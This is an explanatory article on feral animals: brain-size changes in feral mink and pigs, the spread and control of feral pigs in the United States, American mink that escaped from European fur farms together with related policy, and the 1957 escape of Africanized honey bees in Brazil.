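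But the feral mink's brains did not grow. Their braincases had about the same volume as those of farm mink (within 0.3% in males), while their bodies were smaller. Feral males' skulls were 7% shorter than farm males'. Because the measure divides by the cube of skull length, that difference alone raises the ratio by about 24%, enough to account for the whole 22% recovery in males. Similarly, farm mink had larger braincases than wild mink in absolute terms, but breeders had enlarged their bodies even more. Pohle and colleagues acknowledge that body size drove the change, and say that shifts in relative brain size usually happen this way. So the study does not show that feral mink have regained wild brains, only nearly wild proportions.

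It is also unclear how large the farm mink were when they escaped. Gering and colleagues point out that many studies compare feral animals with domestic animals other than the stock they came from. Fur farmers bred mink for size. If they continued to do so after the escapes, the escaped mink were smaller than the farm mink in the sample, and the feral population has changed less than it appears to have.

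Pigs show a different pattern. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, measured the brain cavities of 92 adult pigs and wild boar. The 18 feral pigs from Australia's Northern Territory had brains 14% smaller than those of wild boar and no larger than those of domestic pigs, although the researchers had expected up to 200 years in the outback to favour larger brains. They suggest that drought and hunger favoured smaller brains, which use less energy, and that the pigs' brains have shrunk further since they escaped. The evidence for further shrinkage is weak because the difference between feral and domestic pigs was not statistically significant. The domestic skulls also came from European breeds, while some of the feral pigs' ancestors probably came from China and Timor.

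Cucchi and colleagues also tested whether captivity shrinks a boar's brain within its lifetime. They used 22 wild boar caught at six months old and kept until 25 months, some in a large enclosure and others in a stall of 100 square metres. Their brains were about 6% larger than those of hunted boar, though the difference was not significant. Confinement in a single lifetime therefore probably does not explain why pigs have smaller brains than boar, and inherited differences are the likelier cause. But the boar had spent their first six months in the wild, so the experiment could not test the effects of captivity from birth.

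Time since escape does not predict which feral populations recover:

| Feral population | Time living wild | Brain size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mink, Poland | Under 50 years | 7–8% smaller than in wild mink, relative to skull length | Pohle and colleagues |
| Pigs, Galápagos | Decades | About 30% smaller than in wild boar, relative to body size | Cucchi and colleagues |
| Pigs, northern Australia | Up to about 200 years | 14% smaller than in wild boar, in volume | Cucchi and colleagues |
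| Sheep, Mediterranean islands | Thousands of years | Still smaller than in wild relatives | Cucchi and colleagues |
| Dingoes, Australia | 3,000 years or more | Larger than in domestic dogs of similar body size | Gering and colleagues |

Mink may differ from pigs because people had bred them for only about a century, compared with some 10,000 years for pigs. Breeders had less time to eliminate wild gene variants, and much of what they changed was body size, which natural selection can reduce again fairly easily. Pohle and colleagues favour another explanation. Some close relatives of the mink shrink their skulls and brains in winter and regrow them in spring, so the family may have unusually flexible brains. Farm mink also have smaller brain regions for movement than wild mink, but they have not lost any region entirely. No one has directly tested these explanations. A short history in captivity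 cannot be the only route to a larger brain, since dingoes have larger brains than domestic dogs and descend from dogs, the oldest domestic animal.

Feral animals can also regain brain size without regaining the abilities of their wild ancestors. Feral pigs in Sardinia have larger brains than domestic pigs, with more densely packed neurons in the regions that handle smell. But they do not produce some of the proteins that give wild boar their keen sense of smell.

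### What can and cannot be predicted

The safest prediction is that a feral population will lose traits that make survival or breeding nearly impossible, such as a hen's failure to brood, provided that some founders carry alternative gene variants. If no founder carries them and there are no wild relatives to supply them, the population is more likely to die out.

Predictions about milder traits depend on the place as well as the animal. Natural selection removes black rabbits, for example, but domestic coat colours are common among feral pigs on Pacific islands, perhaps because those colours don't put the pigs at greater risk from predators there. A forecast that the pigs would return to their wild ancestor's colours would have been wrong. Traits that aren't in the animal's own genes can also outlast captivity. Many generations after leaving farms, feral chickens still have gut bacteria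 with some resistance to farm antibiotics.

The speed of change is somewhat easier to predict. It should be faster in animals that breed young, and in large populations and those with mixed ancestry, which have more variants for natural selection to act on. Kauai's chickens and Poland's mink both changed within about half a century. But the genes involved are hard to predict, and for a trait such as brain size even the direction of change is uncertain, as the feral pigs of Australia and Sardinia show.

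Gering and colleagues list as an open question whether animals change in predictable ways when they go feral, and biologists have not yet established whether feral animals share a common set of traits, as many domestic animals do. To find out, researchers would need to compare several feral populations of the same species with the stock that each came from. For most feral populations that stock is long gone, but farms and hatcheries that still lose animals could keep DNA samples from their current stock for later researchers to compare with the escapees and their descendants.

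## How did feral pigs spread across North America?

Feral pigs lived in North America for more than 400 years before they spread across most of the United States. Until the early 1980s they lived mainly in the South-east, California and Hawaii. By 2018 they lived in more than 40 states (McCann, Smyser and colleagues, 2018, *Molecular Population Structure for Feral Swine in the United States*). The better-supported explanations for why they spread so late are that people moved pigs long distances for hunting, and that most of these pigs were probably crosses with wild boar. The pigs' ability to feed themselves and breed quickly does not explain the timing, because they had it throughout those centuries.

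### From Spanish stock to hunting estates

Starting in the 1500s, Spanish explorers released pigs so that later expeditions would have meat. The first pigs in Florida probably came with Juan Ponce de León in 1521 and Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón in 1526, but both expeditions failed and nobody knows what became of the animals. The Hillsborough Soil and Water Conservation District, a local agency in Florida, credits Hernando de Soto with establishing pigs on the mainland. He landed near Tampa in 1539 and travelled through what are now 14 states.

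Later settlers turned their pigs loose in the woods for part of the year to fatten on acorns, and some never came back. McCann and colleagues say that many feral populations began with these strays or gained animals from them. The practice ended when states required owners to fence in their livestock, mostly between the 1930s and the 1960s. Feral pigs stayed in a few regions even though people had released many pigs over centuries and those pigs were used to finding their own food.

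Landowners began importing Eurasian wild boar, the domestic pig's ancestor, in the 1890s. The most influential herd arrived in 1912 at Hooper Bald, a game preserve in the mountains of North Carolina. Some of the boar escaped, bred with local feral pigs and spread into what later became Great Smoky Mountains National Park. People then caught animals that looked like boar and released them elsewhere, including California in 1926, Florida in 1960 and West Virginia in 1971.

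Some of these transfers were legal and official. *Invasion ecology of wild pigs (Sus scrofa) in Florida, USA* (Hernández, Parker and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 3,000 pigs were moved from Florida's state parks and other sensitive areas to public hunting land in the south of the state between 1950 and the 1970s.

*Interpreting and predicting the spread of invasive wild pigs* modelled the pigs' range from 1982 to 2012 and found that their northward spread accelerated from 6.5 to 12.6 km a year.

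### How researchers detect transport by people

Pigs that spread on foot usually settle next to land that pigs already occupy, so their closest relatives live nearby. The farther apart two pigs live, the less alike their DNA is, a pattern geneticists call isolation by distance. People who move pigs by truck break this pattern. They can start a new population far beyond the edge of the range, or introduce a pig whose DNA matches a distant population more closely than it matches its neighbours.

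McCann and colleagues analysed 88 genetic markers in 916 feral pigs from 34 states and 43 wild boar from Spain and Iran. Genetic difference rose with distance in all three regions they tested, but the correlation was much stronger in the West (0.63) than in the centre (0.38) or the East (0.14). In every region they also found genetically similar pigs hundreds of kilometres apart, which they attribute to people moving the animals. The weak correlation in the East does not by itself prove that people trucked pigs, because terrain also affects how pigs mix.

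Pigs in northern California fall into the same genetic group as pigs in the Great Smoky Mountains. This agrees with the historical record, since we would expect the two to match if both descend from the Hooper Bald boar.

The origin of southern Indiana's pigs is less certain. An earlier investigation used local accounts and DNA to conclude that the founders probably came from Louisiana, more than 600 km away. Pigs spreading at 12.6 km a year would take nearly 50 years to cover that distance. McCann and colleagues found some genetic support for a Louisiana origin, but the Indiana pigs were so distinctive that their true source may be missing from the sample. Alternatively, the population may descend from so few animals that chance changed its genetic make-up.

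A more direct clue comes from Florida, which licenses dealers to catch feral pigs and hold them in facilities before selling them for meat or to private hunting preserves. Hernández and colleagues collected DNA from 482 pigs at 39 sites and mapped 390 of these facilities. They found no significant link between geographic distance and genetic difference. Pigs caught closer to a holding facility were more likely to have mixed ancestry and to be recent immigrants or the offspring of immigrants. The researchers suggest that pigs escape from the facilities or during transport, or that people release them on purpose.

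Dealers may simply set up where pigs are already numerous and mix more. Hernández and colleagues had also expected to find more immigrants on public hunting land, but public hunting did not predict where immigrants were found. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the live pig trade spreads pigs than that hunters release them on public land. The researchers say their findings agree with those from California in Tabak, Piaggio and colleagues (2017). *Anthropogenic factors predict movement of an invasive species* looked for human activities associated with the movement of pigs.

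A newer national study used neural networks to predict each pig's birthplace from its DNA. 3tres3 summarises it in *Characterizing feral swine movement across the contiguous United States using neural networks* (2026), and the study's data, published as *Feral swine genotypes and metadata used for identifying translocations*, cover 18,789 samples. The National Deer Association, a hunting and conservation group, reports that the method can locate a pig's birthplace to within about 12 miles (19 km), and that people had moved 18.6% of the sampled pigs during their lifetimes. The true share could be higher or lower, because most samples came from pigs that government staff killed while controlling damage or checking for disease. Even a much smaller share would matter, because one truckload can start a population in a county that had no pigs.

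### Did wild boar ancestry make pigs better invaders?

The largest ancestry study, *Mixed ancestry from wild and domestic lineages contributes to the rapid expansion* (Smyser et al., 2020), used 29,375 genetic markers to compare 6,566 feral pigs from the contiguous United States with a reference set of about 2,500 domestic pigs and wild boar. The vast majority of the feral pigs had mixed ancestry, mainly from older Western breeds of domestic pig and European wild boar. Smyser and colleagues attribute the spread of the past 30 years to animals from established feral populations, not to new escapes from farms or new imports of boar.

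They were surprised that boar ancestry was so widespread, because people had released far more domestic pigs than boar, and had released boar in only a few places. They suggest that crosses with boar may survive and breed better than other feral pigs. In *Natural selection on feralization genes contributed to the invasive spread*, McCann, Piaggio and colleagues (2024) also argue that the rapid spread since the 1980s points to an evolutionary change that made the pigs more invasive.

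However, hunters could have produced the same pattern without natural selection. McCann and colleagues noted in their 2018 study that hunters prefer pigs that look like boar, so people may have chosen those animals to transport. Both explanations could be right. Researchers could distinguish them by following populations to which nobody adds pigs and checking whether boar ancestry becomes more common over several generations.

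An isolated herd in Mohave County, Arizona, descends from domestic pigs that escaped from a ranch before 1900, and still has the floppy ears and prominent foreheads of many farm breeds. Domestic stock can evidently survive for more than a century in the desert, but this herd has not spread widely. Similarly, Australia's early domestic rabbit populations stayed local until rabbits with wild ancestry arrived. The Arizona pigs are only one herd, though, and the surrounding desert may be confining them.

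### Why sport hunting has not stopped them

Feral pigs breed all year. *Feral hogs are running wild in 35 states* (Boyer, Smith and Park, 2026) says that a sow can have two litters a year of 4 to 12 piglets each, and repeats an estimate that a population can double in four months. That estimate can only describe a local population with plenty of food, because at that rate the 7 million pigs estimated nationwide in 2016 would have become 56 million a year later. Even with much slower growth, hunters must kill a large share of the pigs every year to keep numbers level.

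Hunting also gives people a reason to release pigs. The Wildlife Society, an organisation of wildlife professionals, says that illegal transport for hunting has contributed to the pigs' rapid expansion over the past 40 years. Several states have banned the possession or transport of feral pigs, but an officer who stops a trailer may not be able to tell by eye whether the pigs inside are feral. DNA tests can help, because nearly all feral pigs have some wild boar ancestry and most farm pigs do not.

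The third problem is how pigs respond to hunting. Sows and their young live in family groups called sounders. If a hunter shoots one or two members, the rest become more wary, and pigs under heavy hunting pressure move around less by day. *The Complicated Cost of Wild Pigs*, from the trade magazine *Pork Business*, reports that these pigs also move to new areas and start breeding again. It is hard to say how much this adds to the spread, compared with transport by people.

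### The bounty at Fort Benning

Feral pigs had lived at Fort Benning, a 737-square-kilometre army base in Georgia and Alabama, since the mid-1900s. They ate protected reptiles and amphibians, destroyed rare plants and interfered with military training. Hunters killed an average of 939 a year, but the population stayed fairly stable. In June 2007 the base offered $25 per tail to try to eradicate the pigs. It raised this to $40 in January 2008 after participants complained about the cost of fuel.

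Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, were already monitoring the pigs for another project. They set cameras at baited sites in two areas of about 36 square kilometres each and repeated the counts from July 2007 to February 2008. Participants killed 1,138 pigs across the base at a cost of $57,296, or about $50 per pig, including traps and bait. Pig numbers rose anyway:

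| Measure | Southern area, first survey | Southern area, last survey | Northern area, first survey | Northern area, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs per square kilometre | 1.52 | 3.52 | 1.58 | 1.95 |
| Average size of family group | 4.0 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Young per adult female | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Based on the estimated density, about 76 pigs were within range of the cameras in the southern area at the start and about 166 at the end. Hunters killed 78 pigs there in between, about as many as were there at first. Some of the new pigs may have walked in from outside. The rise in density in the northern area was small enough that it could be sampling error.

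Ditchkoff and colleagues blame the design of the programme for part of the increase. Participants put out 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste as bait, which fed the pigs they did not shoot. In the southern area, 45% of the pigs they killed were adult males, which make good trophies. Killing them does little to slow population growth, because one male can mate with many females. Hunters were also free to move elsewhere once pigs became scarce. The total kill was similar to earlier years, so the base may have paid largely for pigs that hunters would have shot anyway.

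The weather also favoured the pigs. A severe drought had reduced their numbers before the study, and the autumn of 2007 brought an unusually heavy crop of acorns. The study had no comparison area without a bounty, so it cannot show that the bounty caused the increase. Density rose less in the northern area, where the base prohibited baiting, so bait may have contributed to the increase. But the northern area was also drier pine woodland, and only seven participants killed pigs there, compared with 29 in the south. The safest conclusion is that this bounty failed to reduce the population during the eight months studied.

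Other bounties have had different problems. Ditchkoff and colleagues point out that a low payment may not persuade anyone to hunt more, while a high one can tempt people to cheat or to breed animals for the reward. Outdoor Life's *$5 Per Tail* describes a scheme in two Texas counties, where grants of $7,500 and $20,000 could pay for at most 1,500 and 4,000 pigs. *Rooting Out Genetic Structure of Invasive Wild Pigs in Texas* reports that the state has about 40% of the country's estimated 6.9 million pigs, which works out to an average of roughly 11,000 per county.

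### Trapping whole family groups

The main alternative is to catch an entire sounder, or group, at once. Trappers use cameras to identify its members and bait an open pen until all of them are used to entering it. They close the gate only when the whole group is inside, then move on to the next group. Field & Stream (2015) reports that Ditchkoff's team at Fort Benning found wild pigs to be highly territorial, which lets trappers clear the land one group at a time.

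Whole-group trapping also removes the animals that most affect population growth. Hanson, a feral pig researcher at Auburn University in Alabama, found that killing pigs slowed growth but that reducing juvenile survival would be the most effective way to slow it. Traps catch sows and piglets together, whereas trophy hunters prefer large males. Earlier trapping at Fort Benning slowed the population's growth, particularly where trappers continued after catches fell.

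This kind of trapping takes more time than ordinary trapping, though, and it works less well if pigs have already learned to avoid traps or can return from neighbouring land. Fortune (2022) reported that the traps the government lends to Texas landowners cost $7,000 or more each.

Neighbours therefore need to cooperate, but each landowner has a reason to leave the work to others. Boyer and colleagues describe how, as a result, nobody does it. Congress tried to solve the problem in 2018 with a $75 million pilot programme that helped landowners to trap together. From 2020 to 2024 the NRCS, the Department of Agriculture's conservation service, spent $41 million on 34 projects in 12 states, which helped more than 6,700 landowners on almost 9 million acres.

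Boyer and colleagues used crop insurance claims to compare counties inside and outside the pilot, before and after it began. Wildlife damage to corn averaged 70 acres (28 hectares) per policy in counties without the programme, and fell to 10 acres (4 hectares) in counties with it. They found no difference for soybeans, wheat, cotton or peanuts. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference by luck. But pigs reportedly damage corn more than any other crop, so a real effect is most likely to appear there. The claims leave out minor crop losses and all damage to property and wildlife habitat, so the study may understate the benefits.

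Hunters disagree about pigs. Many value them for meat and sport, and some landowners earn money from hunts. They can point to studies cited by Ditchkoff and colleagues, in which heavy hunting lowered pig density or crop damage at little or no cost to the government. Other hunters want the pigs gone. Field & Stream warned its readers that pigs would make their hunting worse, and argued that none of the three approaches then in use could succeed alone. Missouri has restricted pig hunting on public land, reasoning that hunting disrupts trapping and encourages people to release more pigs.

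### Numbers, damage and the northern frontier

The number of feral pigs in the United States is uncertain. Fortune reported 6 to 9 million in 2022, up from an earlier estimate of 5 million, and the Department of Agriculture's Climate Hubs estimate more than 6 million. These estimates are too rough to show whether the population has grown since 2016. Feral pigs now live in 35 states, down from more than 40.

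The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the federal agency in charge of pig control, reports that 12 states have eradicated feral pigs since 2014 and that the animals cost the country at least $3.4 billion a year (*Manage the Damage*, updated May 2026). Producers in 13 states lose more than $1.6 billion a year, including $871 million in Texas, according to survey figures given by Emmy Powell of the Texas Farm Bureau. Those losses include working hours and damaged equipment as well as crops.

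Clearing pigs from 12 states was a success, but it is a poor guide to what is possible in Texas. APHIS aims to eliminate pigs where they are few or have recently arrived, and to limit the damage elsewhere. Michael Bodenchuk, who worked on the agency's Texas projects, told Fortune in 2022 that "we won't have the resources to eradicate pigs in Texas in my lifetime". Boyer and colleagues also think complete eradication is nearly impossible. Congress added $105 million to the landowner programme in 2025. By August 2026 the House had passed a bill with another $150 million, but the Senate had not yet debated it.

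Pigs could also return from the north to states that have cleared them. Feral pigs have become established in several Canadian provinces, especially on the Prairies, according to *Feral Swine Management in North America* (2026), a guide from the North American Invasive Species Management Association (NAISMA). The prairie population began when farmers diversified into wild boar and some escaped. The neural-network study summarised by 3tres3 found evidence that pigs have moved from Canada into the northern United States.

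## What happened when American mink left Europe's fur farms?

The American mink, a semi-aquatic relative of the weasel, is native to North America. Fur farmers brought it to Europe in the 1920s and 1930s, and its descendants now live wild in much of the continent. Unlike feral pigs, which spread across the United States largely because people wanted them in new places, mink mostly escaped from farms. The escapes continued for decades, which made it hard to tell whether the mink in the countryside were a self-sustaining population or a steady stream of escapees. Danish biologists have worked on this question for more than 20 years, and the closure of Denmark's farms in 2020 gave them a rare chance to study what happens when the escapes stop.

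### How they got out

Most escapes were small and went unrecorded. Andersen, Rørbæk and colleagues (2023), in *The possible impact of escaped captive American mink (Neogale vison)*, date the first documented feral mink in Denmark to the 1950s. Hunters there killed fewer than 1,000 mink a year in the 1970s and 7,000 to 8,000 a year around 2000. By then Denmark had 2,392 farms with 2.2 million breeding females, the highest concentration in the world, according to Hammershøj (2004), in *Population ecology of free-ranging American mink Mustela vison in Denmark*. Hunters killed the most mink in the areas with the most farms.

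Other mink got out in large groups, some when the Second World War wrecked their farms and others when people in the Soviet Union released them to create populations for fur hunting.

Animal-rights activists have also cut fences and opened cages. After a raid in Essex in 1982, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elegant British rodents prefer food to freedom* reported that the mink came back hungry within 24 hours. In 2008 activists released 6,000 mink in British Columbia and 600 in Utah. The Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a clandestine network that raids farms and laboratories, then claimed to have freed as many as 150 in Oregon, although the farmer counted 215 missing (Los Angeles Times' *Animal activists claim they freed minks, FBI calls group terrorists* (2008)).

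### The Hampshire release of 1998

In the best-known release, Animal Liberation Front (ALF) members let about 6,000 mink out of Crow Hill Farm near Ringwood, beside the New Forest, on the weekend of 8–9 August 1998. The Independent reported that about 2,000 did not leave and 4,000 ran. The government sent 20 trappers to work within ten miles of the farm, according to Farmers Weekly's *MAFF spearheads campaign to capture mink* (1998). Residents shot mink to protect pets and livestock.

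After a week, about 2,000 of the 4,000 mink were still loose and 1,000 were back at the farm, some of which had returned on their own (The Independent). Most of the remaining 1,000 or so were presumably dead. Someone then cut the fence again, and about 500 more escaped. Animal People's *ALF & fur* (1998) reported that by September 2,000 had been shot or trapped, in addition to about 500 caught on the farm. It also reported that mink had killed a caged owl and a kestrel at a sanctuary in the forest.

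What happened to the mink that stayed in the wild is much less clear. The government had tried and failed to eradicate feral mink from Britain between 1965 and 1970, so any survivors probably joined an existing population. Someone who saw a mink in the New Forest a year later could not have known where it came from.

Welfare groups, including the RSPCA, condemned the raid because they expected farm-reared mink to starve (Comerford, *Freed mink bring death to a forest*, 1998). Robin Webb, the ALF's spokesman, defended it by pointing to what would have happened to the animals on the farm (quoted by Snopes). The raid also had a political aim. The government had promised to close Britain's last mink farms, and an ALF spokesman said the group would continue its "extra parliamentary action" until it got new welfare laws (*Activists warn of more fur farm attacks*, Farmers Weekly, 1998).

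Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales in 2000, but the raids probably did little to bring this about, because a minister had announced the plan a month before the Hampshire raid. Len Kelsall, who chaired the fur farmers' trade body and lost about 1,000 mink to a raid in Staffordshire in September 1998, thought the government's promise of a ban had incited the activists (Farmers Weekly's *A thousand mink loose in Staffordshire* (1998)). Nobody was charged over the Hampshire raid, at Crow Hill, and the Metropolitan Police later admitted that an undercover officer had taken part with the force's approval (BBC News' *Ringwood mink fur farm raid sanctioned by police*).

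### Telling farm mink from wild mink

Hammershøj used diet to identify mink that had come from farms. Danish farm feed contained a lot of sea fish, which leaves a different ratio of carbon isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of carbon) in the body than an inland mink's natural diet. A tooth keeps the ratio from the time it grew, but a claw keeps growing, so its ratio shifts within about two months of a change in diet. Comparing the two shows whether a mink grew up on a farm or in the wild, and roughly how long a farm mink has been free.

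She and her colleagues tested 213 mink that trappers had killed between 1998 and 2001 in Thy, in north-western Jutland, and on the Baltic island of Bornholm:

| Group | Teeth | Claws | Share of mink | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped within about two months | Farm diet | Farm diet | 47% | Significantly lower than the other groups |
| Escaped earlier | Farm diet | Natural diet | 31% | About the same as wild mink |
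| Wild (living free for over a year, probably born there) | Natural diet | Natural diet | 21% | About the same as feral mink in Sweden and native mink in the United States |

Nearly 80% of the mink had therefore come from farms. *Methods for the identification of farm escapees in feral mink* notes that the test is imperfect because farm feed also contains meat by-products and wild mink can eat sea fish in harbours and streams. Hammershøj had anticipated the problem with sea fish, but found none in the guts of 211 of the mink and no difference in carbon between coastal and inland animals. A genetic test of 86 mink, which does not depend on diet, put the share from farms at 86%. It agreed with the carbon test for 93% of individuals, which is a good reason to accept the classification.

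A bigger worry is that the sample of trapped mink may overstate the share of farm mink in the countryside. Farm mink are used to people and regular meals, so they may be easier to trap than wild ones.

The survival figures suggest that the welfare groups in Hampshire were right about many of the released mink but not all of them. Escaped mink that lasted two months did as well as wild mink and ate the same prey. Hammershøj attributes this to quick changes in behaviour. The least capable animals may instead have died in the first two months, leaving those that were best able to cope from the start.

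By the winters of 2014–2018, only about 30% of the mink caught in the wild had recently escaped, according to *Estimation of the Age and Reproductive Performance of Wild-Born and Escaped Mink*. On Bornholm the share was 1% (*Diet of Free Ranging American Mink (Neovison vison) in Denmark*). Biologists could now tell escapees by their size, because breeders had raised the average weight of farm mink by 70% in 10 to 15 years.

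Part of the fall from 80% to 30% may reflect the change of method. But in 2002 the Danish government ordered farmers to secure their farms better, and by 2018 hunters were killing fewer than 2,000 mink a year. Meanwhile, the farms' output rose from 11 million pelts a year to about 17 million, so how well farmers contained their mink seems to have mattered more than how many they kept.

### Would the mink last without the farms?

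Escapes may have held back the feral population as well as adding to it. Hammershøj and her colleagues built a computer model in which farm mink carry genes poorly suited to the wild. In the model, mink spread fastest when a moderate number escaped. When many escaped, they kept diluting the genes that natural selection favoured, and in some runs a well-adapted population never formed.

If this is right, closing the farms could make the feral population crash, or it could let a better-adapted population grow larger than before. The outcome depended on how much the favoured genes improved survival, which nobody had measured. Rapid adaptation is plausible, since feral mink in Poland regained brain and body proportions close to those of wild mink in under 50 years.

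In November 2020 the Danish government ordered the killing of all the country's farmed mink, more than 15 million animals, because it feared that a mutated coronavirus would spread from them to people. The government had no legal basis for the order and had to compensate the farmers. Mink farming was banned until January 2023, and only 13 farms had reopened when Andersen and colleagues published their study later that year.

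The researchers determined the ages of 351 mink killed between 2019 and 2022, examined the wombs of 85 adult females, and used the results to simulate each regional population 100 times. Without new escapes, the simulated mink died out after an average of about 15 years in Jutland and 17 in Zealand, the largest Danish island. The researchers give a range of 15 to 30 years to allow for uncertainty in the inputs. They call the Bornholm population stable, but in their standard simulation it died out after about 59 years. With mortality 20% lower, it grew almost to the 500 animals they thought the island could hold.

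*Estimation of the Age and Reproductive Performance*, an earlier analysis, reached a different conclusion from similar evidence. It put annual mortality among wild-born mink at 69% and turnover at 66%, and described the population as both slightly declining and self-sustaining without escapees. Those descriptions conflict, though a small change in either figure would reverse the decline.

Both studies estimated deaths mainly from mink that people had trapped, so their results apply to a population under constant trapping. Mainland mink might last if trapping stopped and would probably disappear sooner if it increased. In the Jutland simulation, raising mortality by 30% brought extinction forward from 15 years to 10. The Jutland birth figures also come from only 15 adult females. Hunters killed only 768 mink across Denmark in the 2021–22 season, which fits the forecast, but the decline had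 begun well before the farms closed.

### Water voles and ground-nesting birds

British conservationists mainly blame mink for the loss of water voles. Andersen and colleagues repeat the common view that mink caused the vole's disappearance in England. Female mink are slim enough to enter the burrows where voles normally hide from predators.

Habitat loss is the other main explanation for the water vole's decline. Water voles need banks with thick vegetation, and farmers drained wetlands, cleared ditches and let cattle graze to the water's edge. The two causes probably make each other worse. A few mink can wipe out the voles on a short, isolated stretch of bank, and there may be no voles nearby to replace them. Mink therefore don't explain the whole decline, but restoring the banks may not be enough where mink still hunt.

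Ireland's parks service, NPWS, calls mink a significant predator of ground-nesting birds, including the very rare curlew and corncrake. In Denmark, Hammershøj found birds in the guts of 35% of mink in Thy and 50% on Bornholm, but none of the birds belonged to an endangered species. However, trappers had caught most of these mink between September and March, outside the nesting season, when there are no eggs or chicks to eat. She says studies of summer diet are still needed.

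American mink may also harm the endangered European mink. American males are larger than European males and ready to breed earlier in the year. A European female that mates with an American male reabsorbs the embryos and rejects other males, so she has no young that year. Hammershøj considered this threat hypothetical because nobody had documented such matings in the wild.

### Trapping

No country had eradicated its established mink when Hammershøj reviewed the record. Iceland's parliament ordered their eradication in 1949 and made every local authority employ hunters, but mink still live in suitable habitat throughout the country. Britain's failed campaign of 1965–70 cost £105,000.

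Traps that kill on contact also catch other animals. In Thy, trappers killed 209 mink in three years, along with 58 polecats, 34 stoats, 10 weasels and 4 stone martens, or about one of these animals for every two mink.

Trappers in the Hebrides and eastern England have used cage traps on floating rafts, because mink travel along the water's edge. A transmitter alerts them when a trap closes, so they don't have to visit empty traps every day and can release other animals alive.

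Culling is most likely to remove mink permanently on remote islands, because mink swim no more than about five kilometres and so cannot return. Velando, Fernández and Piorno studied culling on islands off north-western Spain, where most of the mink killed were juveniles, probably because adults were harder to catch. They argue that killing a large share of the juveniles may be enough to eradicate a small, isolated population, since mink do not live long.

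### The law on mink farming

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1422* (2025) added American mink to the EU's list of invasive species. Member states must ban the breeding, keeping, sale, transport and release of listed species. The mink listing takes effect on 7 August 2027, which gives countries that farm mink time to apply for exemptions.

Humane World for Animals' *EU ban on breeding and keeping American mink* warns that exemptions could let mink farming continue unabated. The raccoon dog's history supports this concern. It has been on the EU's list of invasive species since 2017, according to Fur Free Alliance's *Impact on biodiversity*, yet some EU farms still breed it for fur.

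Denmark voted against listing the mink, and its previous government planned to seek an exemption. In October 2026 the new government decided not to seek one, so the country's last seven farms must close by August 2029 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Keine Ausnahme von EU-Verbot*, 2026). They hold about 15,000 mink (Plant Based News, *Fur-Free Europe*), roughly a thousandth of the number before the cull.

By July 2025, 22 European countries had banned mink farming, 16 of them in the EU, but farmers in Spain, Poland, Greece and Finland still kept about six million animals (Agriland's *EU adds American mink to list of invasive species*). Poland has since adopted a ban.

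The Commission must also decide whether to ban fur farming for all species, as a petition with 1.5 million signatures demanded in 2023. The Commission promised an answer by March 2026 but had not given one by 24 September (Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau* (2026)). Diplomats blamed a disagreement between the offices of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Olivér Várhelyi, the commissioner for animal welfare, who reportedly prefers stricter welfare standards to a ban.

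Supporters of the industry mostly make economic arguments. A leaked Commission document cited "significant economic impacts" on the regions that still produce fur, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency*.

Opponents argue that caging mink is cruel and that fur farms can spread viruses to people. They also dispute the economic case. *The real cost of fur*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites the economist Griffin Carpenter's estimate that the industry earns €183 million a year but causes €437 million in environmental and public health costs. The cost figure depends heavily on the prices assigned to pollution and disease risk. The industry's decline is easier to verify. Carpenter found that sales revenue had fallen by 92% in a decade and that fur farming supported only about 2,000 full-time jobs across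 the EU.

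## How did Africanized honey bees escape and spread?

Africanized honey bees are crosses between a subspecies from southern and eastern Africa and the European honey bees that colonists had brought to the Americas. They descend largely from colonies that left one research apiary in Brazil in 1957, whereas American mink escaped from thousands of European farms over several decades. In less than 50 years, the bees spread across much of South and North America.

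### What Kerr hoped to breed

Brazil has plenty of flowers, but European bees did badly in its hotter regions. The Cornell entomologist Roger Morse, in *Killer Bees* (1991), thought heat and predators were probably the cause. Diseases also killed many colonies from the 1940s, and Brazil produced only about 5,000 tons of honey a year, according to *Aspectos históricos da abelha africanizada e seus impactos na apicultura brasileira* (Drumond, Santos and colleagues, 2026). Beekeepers pressed the agriculture ministry for a breeding programme. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr went to Africa to collect queens, with the approval of the federal and state governments.

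Kerr published his plan in 1957. He had found only one serious fault in the African bees, their aggressiveness, and meant to remove it by crossing them with gentle Italian bees. He expected to have lines that combined African yields and hardiness with Italian temperament by the third and fourth generations. A first cross inherits half its genes from each side, and the genes separate and recombine only in later generations, when a breeder can look for colonies with one trait and not the other. The bees escaped before Kerr could carry out the plan.

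### The queen excluders

Kerr gave the fullest account of the escape to a Brazilian beekeeping magazine in 1984, and Drumond and colleagues reprint it. Of the 133 queens he collected, 47 survived, 46 from around Pretoria in South Africa and one from what is now Tanzania. His team discarded 12 and quarantined the other 35 in a eucalyptus forest near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo. Every hive had a queen excluder, a screen that workers can squeeze through but the larger queen cannot. This keeps the colony from leaving, because a swarm needs its queen.

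Workers can lose pollen as they squeeze through the screen. Kerr said that a visitor noticed the lost pollen, took the excluders off all 35 hives and did not tell the people in charge for ten days. By then 26 colonies had left.

Most later accounts agree on 26 colonies but not on the number of queens. The introduction to *Warwick Kerr Answers*, an interview with Kerr, gives 63 live queens, but Kerr told Coelho (2005), in *Warwick Kerr*, that there were 51. EBSCO's *Killer Bees Invade the United States* says he collected 173, of which fewer than a third survived. Time's *Danger from the African Queens* (1965) says he imported only 20.

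The cause of the escape is less certain than its size. The story of the visitor rests on Kerr's own account, given 27 years after the escape, and he had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. In 2005 he attributed the loss to handling errors. EBSCO blames a careless beekeeper, and Tew (1987), in *Africanized Honey Bees*, wrote that the colonies got free "for reasons not totally understood".

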